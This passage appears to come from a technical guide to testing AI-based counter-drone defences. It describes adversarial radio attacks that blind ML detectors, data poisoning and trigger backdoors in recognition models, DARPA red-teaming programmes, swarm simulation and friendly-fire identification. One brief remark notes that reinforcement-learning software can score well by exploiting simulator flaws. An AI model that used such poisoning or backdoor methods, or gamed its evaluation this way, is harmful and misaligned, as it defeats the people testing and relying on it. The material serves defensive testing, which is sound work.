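An enemy can also jam the defence's sensors or feed them false signals (spoofing). Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, cite the reported capture of a military drone, which observers attributed to false navigation signals. A defence may also depend on satellite navigation to guide its interceptors and synchronise the clocks of separate sensors.

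In a test of jamming or spoofing, engineers vary the power, direction and timing of the interference. They measure the loss of detection range, the number of dropped and false tracks, and the recovery time. They should also record whether the crew received a warning, because an empty screen can mean either a clear sky or a jammed radar. Suppliers may claim that their systems resist interference by changing frequency, comparing sensors or using software to recognise unusual signals.

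Some false signals target the recognition software itself. Many radio detectors turn received signals into a picture of frequency against time and run an image detector on it. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted a specially designed signal alongside a DJI Mavic 2 Zoom's own signal to make five such detectors miss the drone. The table shows the share of the drone's signals that each detector missed, without and with the attack, at three distances from the antenna.

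| Detector | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 3% → 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 1% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 1% → 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 1% → 72% | 5% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 3% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% → 90% | 3% → 91% | 8% → 88% |

Under attack, the detectors missed at most about 18% of the signals from the other drones present, so a crew would still see most of those drones on the screen and might have no reason to suspect interference. Random noise hardly changed the results in the digital tests, so power alone doesn't explain the effect.

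These numbers are striking, but they come from an easy setting. Gazit and colleagues worked in an office, with drones that were switched on but not flying, within 7 metres of the antenna. They tested four drone models digitally but give over-the-air results for only one. In digital tests with the Mavic Pro, the same method failed against two of the five detectors, which kept an average precision of at least 0.9. The attack is also irrelevant to an autonomous weapon that transmits no radio signals. Gazit and colleagues propose adversarial training and a check for abnormal radio signals as protection, but did not test either.

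### Corrupted training data and intrusion

An enemy who can alter the training data can teach the model mistakes before it is deployed, an attack known as poisoning. The enemy can tamper with public datasets or influence the data used for retraining. An army that updates its software with recordings from the front is training it on flights that the enemy chose to make. The National Academies warn that an enemy could use this to shift the retrained model in its favour.

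Some poisoned models contain a backdoor. They work normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps a marking on the drone, and then give the answer the attacker wants. A held-out test set without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, and testers can't try every trigger. Even a row of five squares, each in one of eight colours, has 32,768 versions, and varying its size or position adds more.

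Testers can instead plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model. They vary how much of the training data they corrupt, then measure accuracy with and without the trigger. The National Academies recommend such simulated attacks to check whether a separate monitor detects changes in the model's behaviour during operation. The main protection is to keep the enemy away from the data, with records of where each recording came from and a test set stored separately. If an intruder can also change the test data, testers may miss the weakness the intruder created.

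The National Academies judge that ordinary computer intrusion may be a larger danger than attempts to deceive the recognition software. Someone who gets into the defence's network could change the firing threshold, replace the model or feed it false sensor readings. Testers vary the intruder's starting point and permissions, and measure what the intruder can change, how long it takes and whether the crew finds out. The National Academies recommend "zero trust", under which every user, device and program must prove its identity and permissions, even if it is already inside the network.

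### From GARD to SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on such attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). To explain the need for it, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Defences at the time protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance, and GARD was meant to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

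GARD's most visible products are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) described Armory as a testbed where researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, then change the scenarios to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. DARPA's *GARD* page also lists APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches, and a collection of deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise on. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

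Repeatable tests of known attacks let engineers compare defences, but they don't show whether an enemy could carry out any of the attacks in war. DARPA started a second programme, SABER, to find out. It is building a red team that combines printed objects, electronic warfare, computer intrusion and attacks on AI models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two planned exercises. In one, the team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it will try to make autonomous drones fail their missions.

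Neither exercise tests a counter-drone defence, although the methods could carry over. The programme is also recent. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. European plans are at a similar stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, lists a baseline for adversarial testing as work for 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark for 2027–2029.

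### Setting up a red-team test

A red team's result means little unless readers know what the attackers knew. In a white-box test, the attackers have the model itself. In a gray-box test, they know part of it, such as its general design, and in a black-box test, they know neither its design nor its contents. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme will use all three, plus a "hidden-box" level with even less access.

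The table gives the range of average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom across the five detectors in Gazit and colleagues' digital tests.

| What the attacker had | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 |
| The detector itself | 0.00–0.08 |
| A copy of the same design, trained on other recordings | 0.35–0.62 |
| Only detectors of other designs | 0.33–0.64 |

The attack was much weaker without access to the real detector, but it still had some effect. Even the attackers in the last row had an advantage, because they trained their substitute detectors on recordings that used the same equipment and the same four drone models.

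The test plan should also set limits on the attackers' money, days of work, computing power, and the number of times they may watch the defence respond. A team allowed one attempt represents a different enemy from a team that can send a cheap drone every night and observe what happens. The depot's owners could pay for both tests and report the results separately.

The attackers must then be able to adapt. Suppose engineers train the software to recognise the first disguise, and its success rate against that disguise rises from 40% to 90%. This shows only that the software handles that disguise, so the red team needs time to study the improved version and try something else. SABER allows for this by scheduling experiments in months one, three, six and nine of each exercise. After each round, testers should also repeat the old attacks and the undisguised flights.

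Most teams will begin with digital tests because they can try thousands of variations with little effort. They then build the promising ones, photograph them at different distances and angles, and finally fly them against the complete defence with its crew. The plan should keep a few examples of each type for the physical tests, including some that did poorly in the digital ones. If Du's team had built only the patches that reduced confidence most in Woo and Lee's digital test, it would have left out the roof patches, which worked better outdoors.

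When a red team tests many disguises, some can appear to work purely by chance. Suppose it flies 40 disguises five times each against a defence that misses 20% of all drones, and none of the disguises changes that rate. There is still a 91% chance that at least one will get through on three or more of its five flights and look like a serious threat. The team should therefore settle on a final design for its best disguise, fly it again, and count only the new flights towards the reported success rate.

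Testers should record the effort behind each success. DARPA combines effort and effect in one score for the red team:

score = 1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. DARPA sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c* for each exercise. A higher score means a more effective red team. The following figures are invented.

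| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score, equal weights of ⅓ | Score, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Crude | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that removes 80% of the system's performance. The sophisticated attack scores highest when most of the weight is on performance. DARPA presents the score as a way to explore trade-offs, and it may be useful for tracking one team's progress, but a buyer learns more from the three separate figures.

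### Would these attacks work in war?

Many engineers doubt that an enemy could deceive an AI-based defence on a battlefield. An attacker there seldom has access to the model, can't control the light or the viewing angle, and faces several sensors at once. Laboratory demonstrations usually remove these obstacles, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges. DARPA's *SABER* page describes attacks on AI as theoretical and says they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The National Academies think attacks that need unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected system.

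The objection applies strongly to finely designed patterns but much less to crude deception. Camouflage and decoys need no access to the model, and they don't rely on a precise quirk that a change of angle would spoil. Russia has mixed cheap unarmed drones with its Shahed attack drones over Ukraine, which shows that its commanders think decoys are worth using, but not how often they fooled the defenders. Woo and Lee's results also suggest that crude methods can work, though they tested only digital images. Random patterns that weren't designed to deceive the detector cut its average precision from 56% to 20%.

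Secrecy also protects counter-drone software less than it protects many military systems. An interceptor that carries its own recognition model may miss and land on the enemy's side of the front, where engineers can try to extract the model. The white-box test would then be the realistic one. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which an army could hold back so that the enemy cannot study them in peacetime.

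A tester with a limited budget should therefore start by flying cheap physical disguises and decoys against the whole defence. A smaller share of the money should go to designed patterns, mostly to test models that an enemy could capture or closely copy.

### When several sensors help

The most common way to counter deception is sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors, because a pattern that fools a camera does not change a radar echo. Khanfor and colleagues, for example, recommend combining colour and infrared pictures with sound and radio data to tell drones from birds. How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensor data.

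Suppose a camera and a radar each recognise 90% of drones and mislabel 1% of birds as drones, and their errors are independent. A disguise cuts the camera's recognition rate to 20% without affecting the radar. A decoy fools the radar every time and the camera 1% of the time.

| Result | One sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain drones recognised | 99% | 81% |
| Disguised drones recognised | 92% | 18% |
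| Birds labelled as drones | 2% | 0.01% |
| Decoys labelled as drones | 100% | 1% |

If the defence needs only one sensor to detect a threat, it resists the disguise but responds to every decoy. If it needs both sensors to agree, it ignores nearly all the decoys, but the disguise works better than it would have against the radar alone. An enemy who learns which rule the defence uses can choose the deception that works against it.

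Many systems weigh the evidence instead of using a fixed rule, and then one confident sensor can overrule the rest. Suppose that drones and birds are equally likely beforehand. The radar reading is 9 times as likely from a drone as from a bird, which by itself gives a 90% chance of a drone. But the deceived camera produces a reading that is normally 99 times as likely from a bird. If the software treats the two readings as independent, the chance of a drone is:

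9 / (9 + 99) = 8%

The calculation would be correct if the camera were behaving as usual, but the disguise has changed its behaviour. Software can give less weight to conflicting evidence, but it still has to identify which sensor is unreliable.

Sensors may also depend on each other. In many defences the radar directs the camera, so the camera misses any drone that the radar misses and adds no protection when the radar is jammed. A single deception can also defeat several sensors. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), three-dimensional objects can deceive all of a small drone's own sensors at once, even when their readings are checked against each other. If a disguise fools the camera and the radar 60% of the time each, it fools both 36% of the time when the errors are independent, but up to 60% when they tend to occur together.

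Testers can find out which by deceiving each sensor alone, then all of them together, and logging each sensor's output separately. They can then replay the recordings without the deceived sensor's data. If the defence does better without that data, the fusion software has let bad data from one sensor outweigh good data from the others, and the crew needs a way to notice this and switch the sensor off.

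## Using simulation to test attacks by many drones

An enemy can overwhelm a defence without deceiving it. If enough drones arrive together, some will get through while the defence is engaging the others, even if every sensor works perfectly. Testers can't find this limit by flying one target at a time, and they can afford only a few trials with many targets. They need simulation for the rest, and its results depend on what the programmers assumed about the sensors, the interceptors and the enemy.

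### Why testers can't fly enough large raids

Suppose the depot's owners want to show, with 95% confidence, that the defence stops every drone in at least 90% of raids by 12 attackers. As with single drones, this takes 29 raids without a failure, which means 348 target flights. The testers can't count each drone as a separate run, because all 12 face the same crew and radar at the same moment. Covering the eight combinations of light, background and radio link would take 232 raids and 2,784 target flights, and would still not show how the defence handles a larger raid, such as one by 20 drones.

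CURTAIN CALL, a U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) project, shows how little a live test of this kind may establish. *AFRICOM explores drone swarm technology to counter emerging threats* (Weiler, 2026) describes a system built from commercially available drones and sensors. When the sensors detect a threat, they alert an operator, who can launch a "curtain" of drones to intercept it. The second field test, held at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from 27 April to 1 May 2026, compared an attack by a single drone with a coordinated attack by several. *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (Weiler, 2026) reports that the defence tracked the attackers and responded faster than in earlier tests.

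AFRICOM's account does not give the response times or the numbers of attackers and interceptions. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, concluded that the result should be described as "tracked" rather than "defeated". The test is evidence that the sensors, the operator and the defending drones can work together against several attackers, but it does not indicate how many would get through.

The defence used nine interceptors in a three-by-three pattern, which AFRICOM's chief innovation officer called a "zone defense" in Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones* (2026). In team sports, this means each defender guards an area instead of following one opponent. If CURTAIN CALL works that way, attacking drones that all fly through the same area might meet only one interceptor. Testers could simulate hundreds of such attacks, then use real drones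 to repeat the few that the defence handled worst.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people use simulated equipment, and in constructive testing the people are simulated too. The Department of Defense recommends combining the three for encounters that are large, complex or risky.

At the depot, testers might fly two real target drones while a computer adds ten simulated ones to the crew's screen. The crew would handle all 12 tracks from their usual cabin, using their usual command software. This would show how long they take to approve a ninth shot while eight others are under way. Neither a flight by two drones nor a purely constructive simulation could measure that.

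The result depends on where the simulated drones enter the system. If the computer adds them as finished tracks, they bypass the radar and the recognition software, so the test leaves out any detection or classification errors. Feeding artificial echoes into the radar receiver tests more of the system, but the echoes have to be realistic. A simulated interception also can't show whether a real interceptor would have hit.

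Constructive simulations are useful mainly because they are quick to repeat. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026), one simulated raid by ten drones took an average of 2.6 seconds on a laptop processor. A simulation that includes the defence's actual software may be much slower. The Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster makes the test less realistic. If each raid took three minutes, 5,000 raids would take 250 hours on one computer. To run this kind of simulation, the buyer also needs a contract that gives the testers access to the software.

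### How a defence runs out of time

Suppose the depot has two firing channels, each able to engage one drone at a time. An engagement takes 6 seconds, and attackers stay within reach for 30 seconds. If 12 arrive simultaneously, the most the defence can engage is:

2 × (30 / 6) = 10

At least two drones get through, however accurate the recognition software is. If each engagement has an 80% chance of success, the defence stops an average of eight of the 12 drones, or 67%. If the drones came one at a time, it would stop 80% of them with one shot at each, and it would have time for a second shot.

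Small changes in timing can matter more than accuracy:

| Change | Engagements per channel | Attackers engaged, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| First shots start one second late | 4 | 8 |
| Each engagement takes 5 seconds | 6 | 12 |
| Attackers stay within reach for 36 seconds | 6 | 12 |
| A third firing channel | 5 | 12 |

A one-second delay means two fewer engagements, because neither channel can complete its fifth before the drones are out of reach. Faster software could therefore help even if it recognised drones no better than the old version.

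The outcome also depends on when the attackers arrive. If two of the 12 drones arrived six seconds after the others, the defence could engage all 12, because the late pair would still be within reach when the channels finished with the first ten. A test that launches targets at convenient intervals can miss the problem, so the requirement should state both the number of attackers and how close together they arrive.

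### Choosing targets and the order of fire

To reach the limit of ten, the two channels must also choose different targets. If both always fire at the nearest drone, they engage only five drones, twice each. If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping its target, they stop an average of 4.8 drones this way, compared with eight if they fire at different drones. Against a raid of only five drones, however, firing twice at each is better because it stops an average of 4.8, compared with four for one shot each.

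Assignment software has to balance these aims. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) describes a rule for assigning interceptor drones to attackers in a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. The first interceptor sent after an attacker adds 1 point, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The software subtracts up to 0.25 points for each interceptor, in proportion to its distance from its target, and chooses the assignment with the highest total.

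For example, suppose interceptor A is 1 km from drone X and 3 km from drone Y, while interceptor B is 2 km from X and 5 km from Y. Both interceptors are closer to X than to Y.

| Assignment | Points for coverage | Subtracted for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue X | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| A pursues X, B pursues Y | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| A pursues Y, B pursues X | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

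The best plan sends interceptor A past its nearest target to Y, because interceptor B is even farther from Y. Software that considers one interceptor at a time could miss this plan.

Pandey and Muniraj measured how much such short-sighted choices weaken a defence, using simulated raids by ten attackers against six defenders. When their software considered all the pairings of defenders and attackers together, the defenders kept every attacker out of the protected zone in 23 of 100 runs. With a "greedy" rule, which picks the best available pairing without considering what it leaves for the other defenders, they did so in only 7. The first interception came at almost the same time under both rules, so a test that measured only that time would have missed the difference. More elaborate software wasn't always better. A version that ranked attackers only by time succeeded in 26 runs, and the difference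 from the full version's 23 could be due to chance.

The order of fire matters when some drones will be out of reach sooner than others. Suppose one channel faces a drone that will be out of reach in 6 seconds and another in 12. The channel can engage both if it starts with the first, but only one if it starts with the second. When the defence can't engage every drone, it also has to decide which ones to leave. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses a simulator that gives each drone a speed, a size, an explosive power and a target, so testers can compare firing orders by the damage caused by the drones that get through, instead of counting a decoy and a large bomb as equal.

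Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, often in a simulator. If testers then use the same simulator, the software may score well because it has learned to exploit the simulator's flaws. They should test it in a separately built simulator and in live flights.

### Why the average number of leakers is not enough

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the same raid many times, drawing new random values for variables such as the attackers' starting positions, the detection distance and whether each shot hits. The resulting distribution shows how often two drones get through, how often three do, and so on.

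The first column of figures below assumes that the depot's defence engages 10 of 12 attacking drones and that each shot has an independent 80% chance of success. The second column assumes that the chance is 90% in four raids out of five but 40% in the fifth, perhaps because fog affects every shot in that raid. In both columns, the average chance is 80% and an average of four drones get through.

| Leakers | Independent shots | Shots affected by shared conditions |
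|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28% |
| 3 | 27% | 31% |
| 4 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | 9% | 3% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 17% |

If the depot could survive six drones getting through but not seven, the second defence would be more than five times as likely to lose it as the first. A simulation that draws the result of each shot independently would miss this danger, so testers have to include conditions that affect the whole raid.

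Allen's results show how misleading the average can be when letting even one attacker through counts as failure. Each simulated raid had 8 to 12 attackers, and in some trials the drones made random evasive turns. The table gives the results of the trials with evasive turns for three tactics.

| Tactic | Average share of drones intercepted | Raids in which every drone was stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% |
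| Spread interceptors by the points rule | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Plan against an enemy who responds | 99.1% | 96.8% |

A defence that stops four-fifths of drones can still let at least one through in most ten-drone attacks. If each drone had an independent 80.2% chance of being stopped, the defence would stop all ten only 11% of the time, which is close to what Allen found.

The third tactic uses game theory to look for a pair of plans, one for each side, where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Its success rate is only slightly higher than that of the points rule, and the 95% ranges for the two rates overlap. But Allen ran both tactics on the same 500 randomly generated raids, so neither faced easier ones. Comparing the results raid by raid, he calculated a 99.9% probability that the game-theory tactic has the higher success rate. That probability applies only within the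 simulation, which leaves out many of the difficulties of a real interception.

### How errors in the model change the result

Allen gives the defenders the exact position of every drone at all times and unlimited communication. The aircraft never change height. There are always at least as many interceptors as attackers, and the interceptors are faster, at 70 to 80 metres per second against 45 to 55. The 96.8% result therefore doesn't apply to a raid with more drones than there are interceptors, or to the fastest attacker the depot faces, which flies at 130 metres per second.

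The simulation is even more generous in how it counts hits. It advances in steps of one second, so a fast interceptor could pass its target between steps without registering a hit. To compensate, Allen enlarges the distance that counts as an interception when the interceptor approaches slowly from behind. With typical values, his formula gives an interceptor flying at 75 metres per second directly behind a drone flying at 50 metres per second a hit from about 76 metres away. At Yuma, by contrast, real interceptors reached their targets and only grazed them. The simulation is better evidence about which tactic brings interceptors close to their targets than about how many drones they would destroy.

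The way sensors are simulated can have an equally large effect. With perfect sensing, Pandey and Muniraj's defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs. With uncertain sensing, in which the chance of detection fell with distance and noise, they intercepted 85.6%. The expected number of attackers getting through in a raid of ten rose from 0.01 to 1.44. Simulating another million raids with perfect sensing would have made the first estimate more precise, but would not have shown the effect of uncertain sensing.

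Even the 85.6% depends on favourable assumptions about the defenders. They could fly at least three and a half times as fast as any attacker. Six of them could stop ten attackers because each could intercept one and go on to another, which an interceptor that destroys itself by ramming can't do.

The simulated enemy needs the same scrutiny. Allen's attackers turn at times fixed before the raid begins and cannot see the interceptors. His third tactic assumes a clever opponent but was not tested against one. Pandey and Muniraj's attackers normally take the fastest route to the protected zone. The two researchers also tried attackers that wandered, weaved or approached from the flank, but they describe only one such run, in which the defenders stopped all ten attackers. An enemy who watched the defence and held back half the drones until the defenders had used up their interceptors might do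 much better than any of these simulated attackers.

Testers should therefore vary each uncertain assumption across its plausible range and see how much the result changes. If detecting the drones two seconds later hardly changes the number that get through, testers need not put much effort into measuring that delay. If the number doubles, the delay should be among the first things they measure in live flights.

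### Searching for attacks that succeed

A raid has more possible versions than testers could list by hand. The attackers can vary their number, spacing, height, direction and speed, and mix in decoys. In an automated search, a program tries some versions, scores how close each came to defeating the defence, and generates new ones similar to the most dangerous. It repeats this until it finds failures or runs out of time. The score needs to be gradual, such as how near any attacker got to its target, because a pass or fail result doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

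The program can also look for boundaries where a small change alters the outcome. At the depot it would find that the defence can engage ten simultaneous attackers but not 11, or that a one-second delay means two fewer engagements. The Department of Defense notes that such methods need only a system's inputs and outputs, so they work even when testers don't fully understand the AI inside it.

The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate in combat. Suppose the defence fails against 80% of raids from two opposite directions and 5% of all others, and that two-sided raids would make up 2% of attacks. The expected failure rate is:

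0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

If a search used half its runs on two-sided raids, the measured failure rate would be 42.5%. Testers can correct for this by weighting each kind of raid by its expected share of attacks, as in the formula, but they should also report the 80% failure rate separately, as with disguised drones.

Some of the failures will come from faults in the simulator. In Allen's model, the enlarged hit distance shrinks to about 3 metres when the two aircraft approach each other at 100 metres per second or more. In a head-on encounter they can close by about 125 metres in a single time step, so the interceptor will usually jump past its target. An automated search using this model might therefore rate flying straight at the interceptors as an excellent attack. Before the defence is redesigned, testers should replay each failure with shorter time steps or a more detailed model,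 then test a few of those that remain in real flights.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because it can explore only the tactics and conditions in the simulator. Carmakers and other civilian industries developed much of this kind of testing, and they did not have to deal with an enemy in war. Sofia and colleagues argue that such methods still need validation under adversarial conditions.

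### Checking the simulation against live flights

Predicting future flights is a fairer test of a simulation than reproducing a past trial, because engineers can adjust the simulation until it matches the past results. Before the flights, the testers stop changing the simulation, enter the conditions planned for each flight, and record its predictions with a range for each. Afterwards, they rerun it with the actual weather and target paths, changing nothing else, to separate errors in the simulation from errors in the forecast of conditions.

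They should compare each step of the engagement as well as the number of leakers. A simulation that detects drones too early but makes interceptors miss too often may predict the right number of leakers because the two errors cancel out, but its predictions will be wrong when conditions change. For the depot, useful measurements include the distance of first detection, the time the crew takes to approve a shot, the length of each engagement and how closely each interceptor passes its target.

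Suppose the simulation predicts engagements of 5 to 7 seconds, but live ones take about 8. With roughly two extra seconds per engagement, each channel can complete only three in 30 seconds. The defence can then engage six of 12 attackers instead of ten, so at least six get through instead of two.

The width of the predicted ranges also matters. If each range is supposed to contain the true result 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 independent measurements should fall inside. If only 11 do, the ranges are too narrow. If all 20 do because the simulation predicted engagements lasting anywhere from 1 to 60 seconds, it passes the test, but its ranges are too wide to be useful. New flights are needed after any correction to the simulation, as they are after a change to the defence's own software.

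Agreement between two simulations is much weaker evidence. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three simplified models with the average of 200 Monte Carlo runs of a battle between 200 defenders and 2,066 attackers. Two of the models gave survival rates similar to the Monte Carlo simulation's, and one did not. Comparing simulations is a good way to find a simplification that goes too far, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as an unrealistic range of fire.

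Engineers should investigate surprising results even before the live flights. Pandey and Muniraj found that faster defenders did not always do better, and they attribute this to an interaction between speed, sensing and assignment. With only 100 runs per setting, chance could also explain much of it. In another test they made the sensing rules stricter, which should have made the defence's job harder, yet successful runs rose from 23 to 27 in 100. More runs would show whether these differences are real. If they are, the engineers should find out what causes them before relying on the model to choose a sensor.

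The validation report should list the conditions in which live flights support the simulation. If the testers have flown only daytime raids of up to four drones at up to 40 metres per second, they have no direct evidence that the simulation is accurate for a night raid by 12 drones at 130 metres per second. Some problems may appear only in larger raids, and the simulation will omit them unless its developers thought to include them. For example, radar tracks can merge when drones fly close together, radio links can become congested, and an interceptor may mistake another interceptor for its target.

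Testers can gradually check the simulation against larger attacks by using it to predict the results of raids by two, four and eight drones, then flying each raid. AFRICOM plans to use its CURTAIN CALL data to support modelling and simulation, and its comparison of single and coordinated attacks could provide the first two data points. If the budget allows only one raid by 12 drones, the testers should fly it last and publish the prediction beforehand. A single raid can't establish how often the defence would succeed, but if eight drones got through when the simulation had confidently predicted two, that would be enough to show that the simulation is wrong.

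## Checking that the defence and its crew spare friendly aircraft

Attackers are rarely the only aircraft near a military site. Friendly drones return from missions, helicopters carry the wounded, and airliners may pass overhead. A defence that stops all 12 drones in a raid but also brings down a helicopter has failed, yet it would get a perfect score in a simulation that contains only attackers. Testers therefore have to examine identification, the step that determines whose aircraft the defence is tracking, and how the crew act on the result.

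### How a defence recognises a friend

An IFF set on the ground sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Military versions encrypt the exchange, so an enemy without the current key can't easily produce a valid reply. A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be off, broken or loaded with an old key, the aircraft's body may block its antenna, or the ground set may have failed.

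Crews have to fill the gap with other evidence, all of which can mislead them:

| Evidence | What suggests a friend | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A valid coded reply | Faulty equipment, an old key, or a reply matched to the wrong track |
| Flight plan | A listed flight is due at that place and time | A late take-off, a changed mission, or a flight that nobody listed |
| Shared track | Another unit followed the aircraft from a friendly base | A lost data link, or two units' tracks that the software fails to match |
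| Behaviour | The aircraft keeps to an agreed route, height and speed | Damage or bad weather forces it off the route, or an enemy copies the route |

Suppose a drone approaches the fuel depot from the east at 18:12 and sends no reply. The flight list shows a friendly reconnaissance drone due back from the east between 18:00 and 18:20, and a neighbouring unit's radar has followed this one since take-off. The crew can reasonably let it land. If the same drone is half an hour late and the data link to the neighbouring unit is down, the crew has neither the match with the flight list nor the radar track. They can't tell from its behaviour whether it is friendly, because both a returning drone and an attacking one would fly towards the base.

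The clues can also fail together. If updates to the flight list travel over the same link as the shared tracks, losing that link removes both, and a crew that thinks it has four independent checks may be left with only two.

### Why small drones often lack a friendly signal

Fighter aircraft carry IFF transponders as standard, but most small drones don't. A transponder adds weight, cost and power consumption to a drone that its owner may expect to lose within a week. Its transmissions can help the enemy find the drone, and if the drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy could capture its secret equipment.

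Civilian signals do little to help a defence recognise friendly aircraft. Airliners transmit their identity and position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), but American rules generally forbid small civilian drones from doing so, partly to keep the channel clear. Many of these drones instead use Remote ID, a short-range broadcast. Neither signal is encrypted, so an enemy can imitate both.

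For small drones, identification depends heavily on flight lists, agreed routes and people telling each other what they have launched. Image recognition can't replace these methods when both sides fly the same model. A test that gives every friendly drone a working transponder would leave out the hardest cases.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley worked for the Army Research Laboratory, whose staff studied the crews' part in the shootdowns at an Army general's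 request.

The equipment had two known weaknesses. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode then in use, "performed very poorly". The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The other weakness was in the classification software. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown the software could mislabel tracks, but that later upgrades did not fully correct this.

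Crews also lacked information from outside their battery. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Even the link to its battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that urged units to operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". Air defenders use that term for a unit cut off from its headquarters, so the advice was probably about communication as well as software.

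Training made matters worse. Army investigators whom Hawley quotes criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operator training left out warnings about the software's errors. Crews therefore had little reason to doubt the display, and Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Patriot ran largely automatically, a mode suited to heavy missile attacks, but over 30 days its crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 friendly sorties.

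Silence on IFF was poor evidence that an object was hostile because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. If IFF had failed on only 1% of the friendly sorties, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine enemy missiles. Without considering its speed or path, a silent object would then have had only about a 2% chance of being hostile. The Defense Science Board called for agreed return routes for friendly aircraft as well as a repair to the IFF.

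The shootdown rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly sortie. Hawley gives two wrong engagements among 11 by US Patriot units, or 18%, which the Army found unacceptable. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Two shootdowns in 41,000 friendly sorties is about one in 20,000, well inside the depot's limit of one in 1,000. Many of those sorties may never have come within a Patriot's range, which would make the system look safer than it was. The depot's limit would also be far too loose for a large air campaign, since it would allow 41 shootdowns in 41,000 flights within range. Before accepting any proposed limit, the owners should multiply it by the number of friendly flights they expect.

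Neither shootdown is known to have involved machine learning. Hawley counts all nine ballistic missile engagements as successes, but the Defense Science Board counts eight and calls the ninth a probable success. The panel also warns that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the friendly-fire incidents.

The Army later upgraded Patriot, partly to improve identification. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that Patriot interceptors hit all nine of their targets in flight tests in the 2016 financial year. One of those targets represented an aircraft. These hits are evidence that the missiles work, but they don't measure how often a crew would spare a friendly aircraft.

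### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

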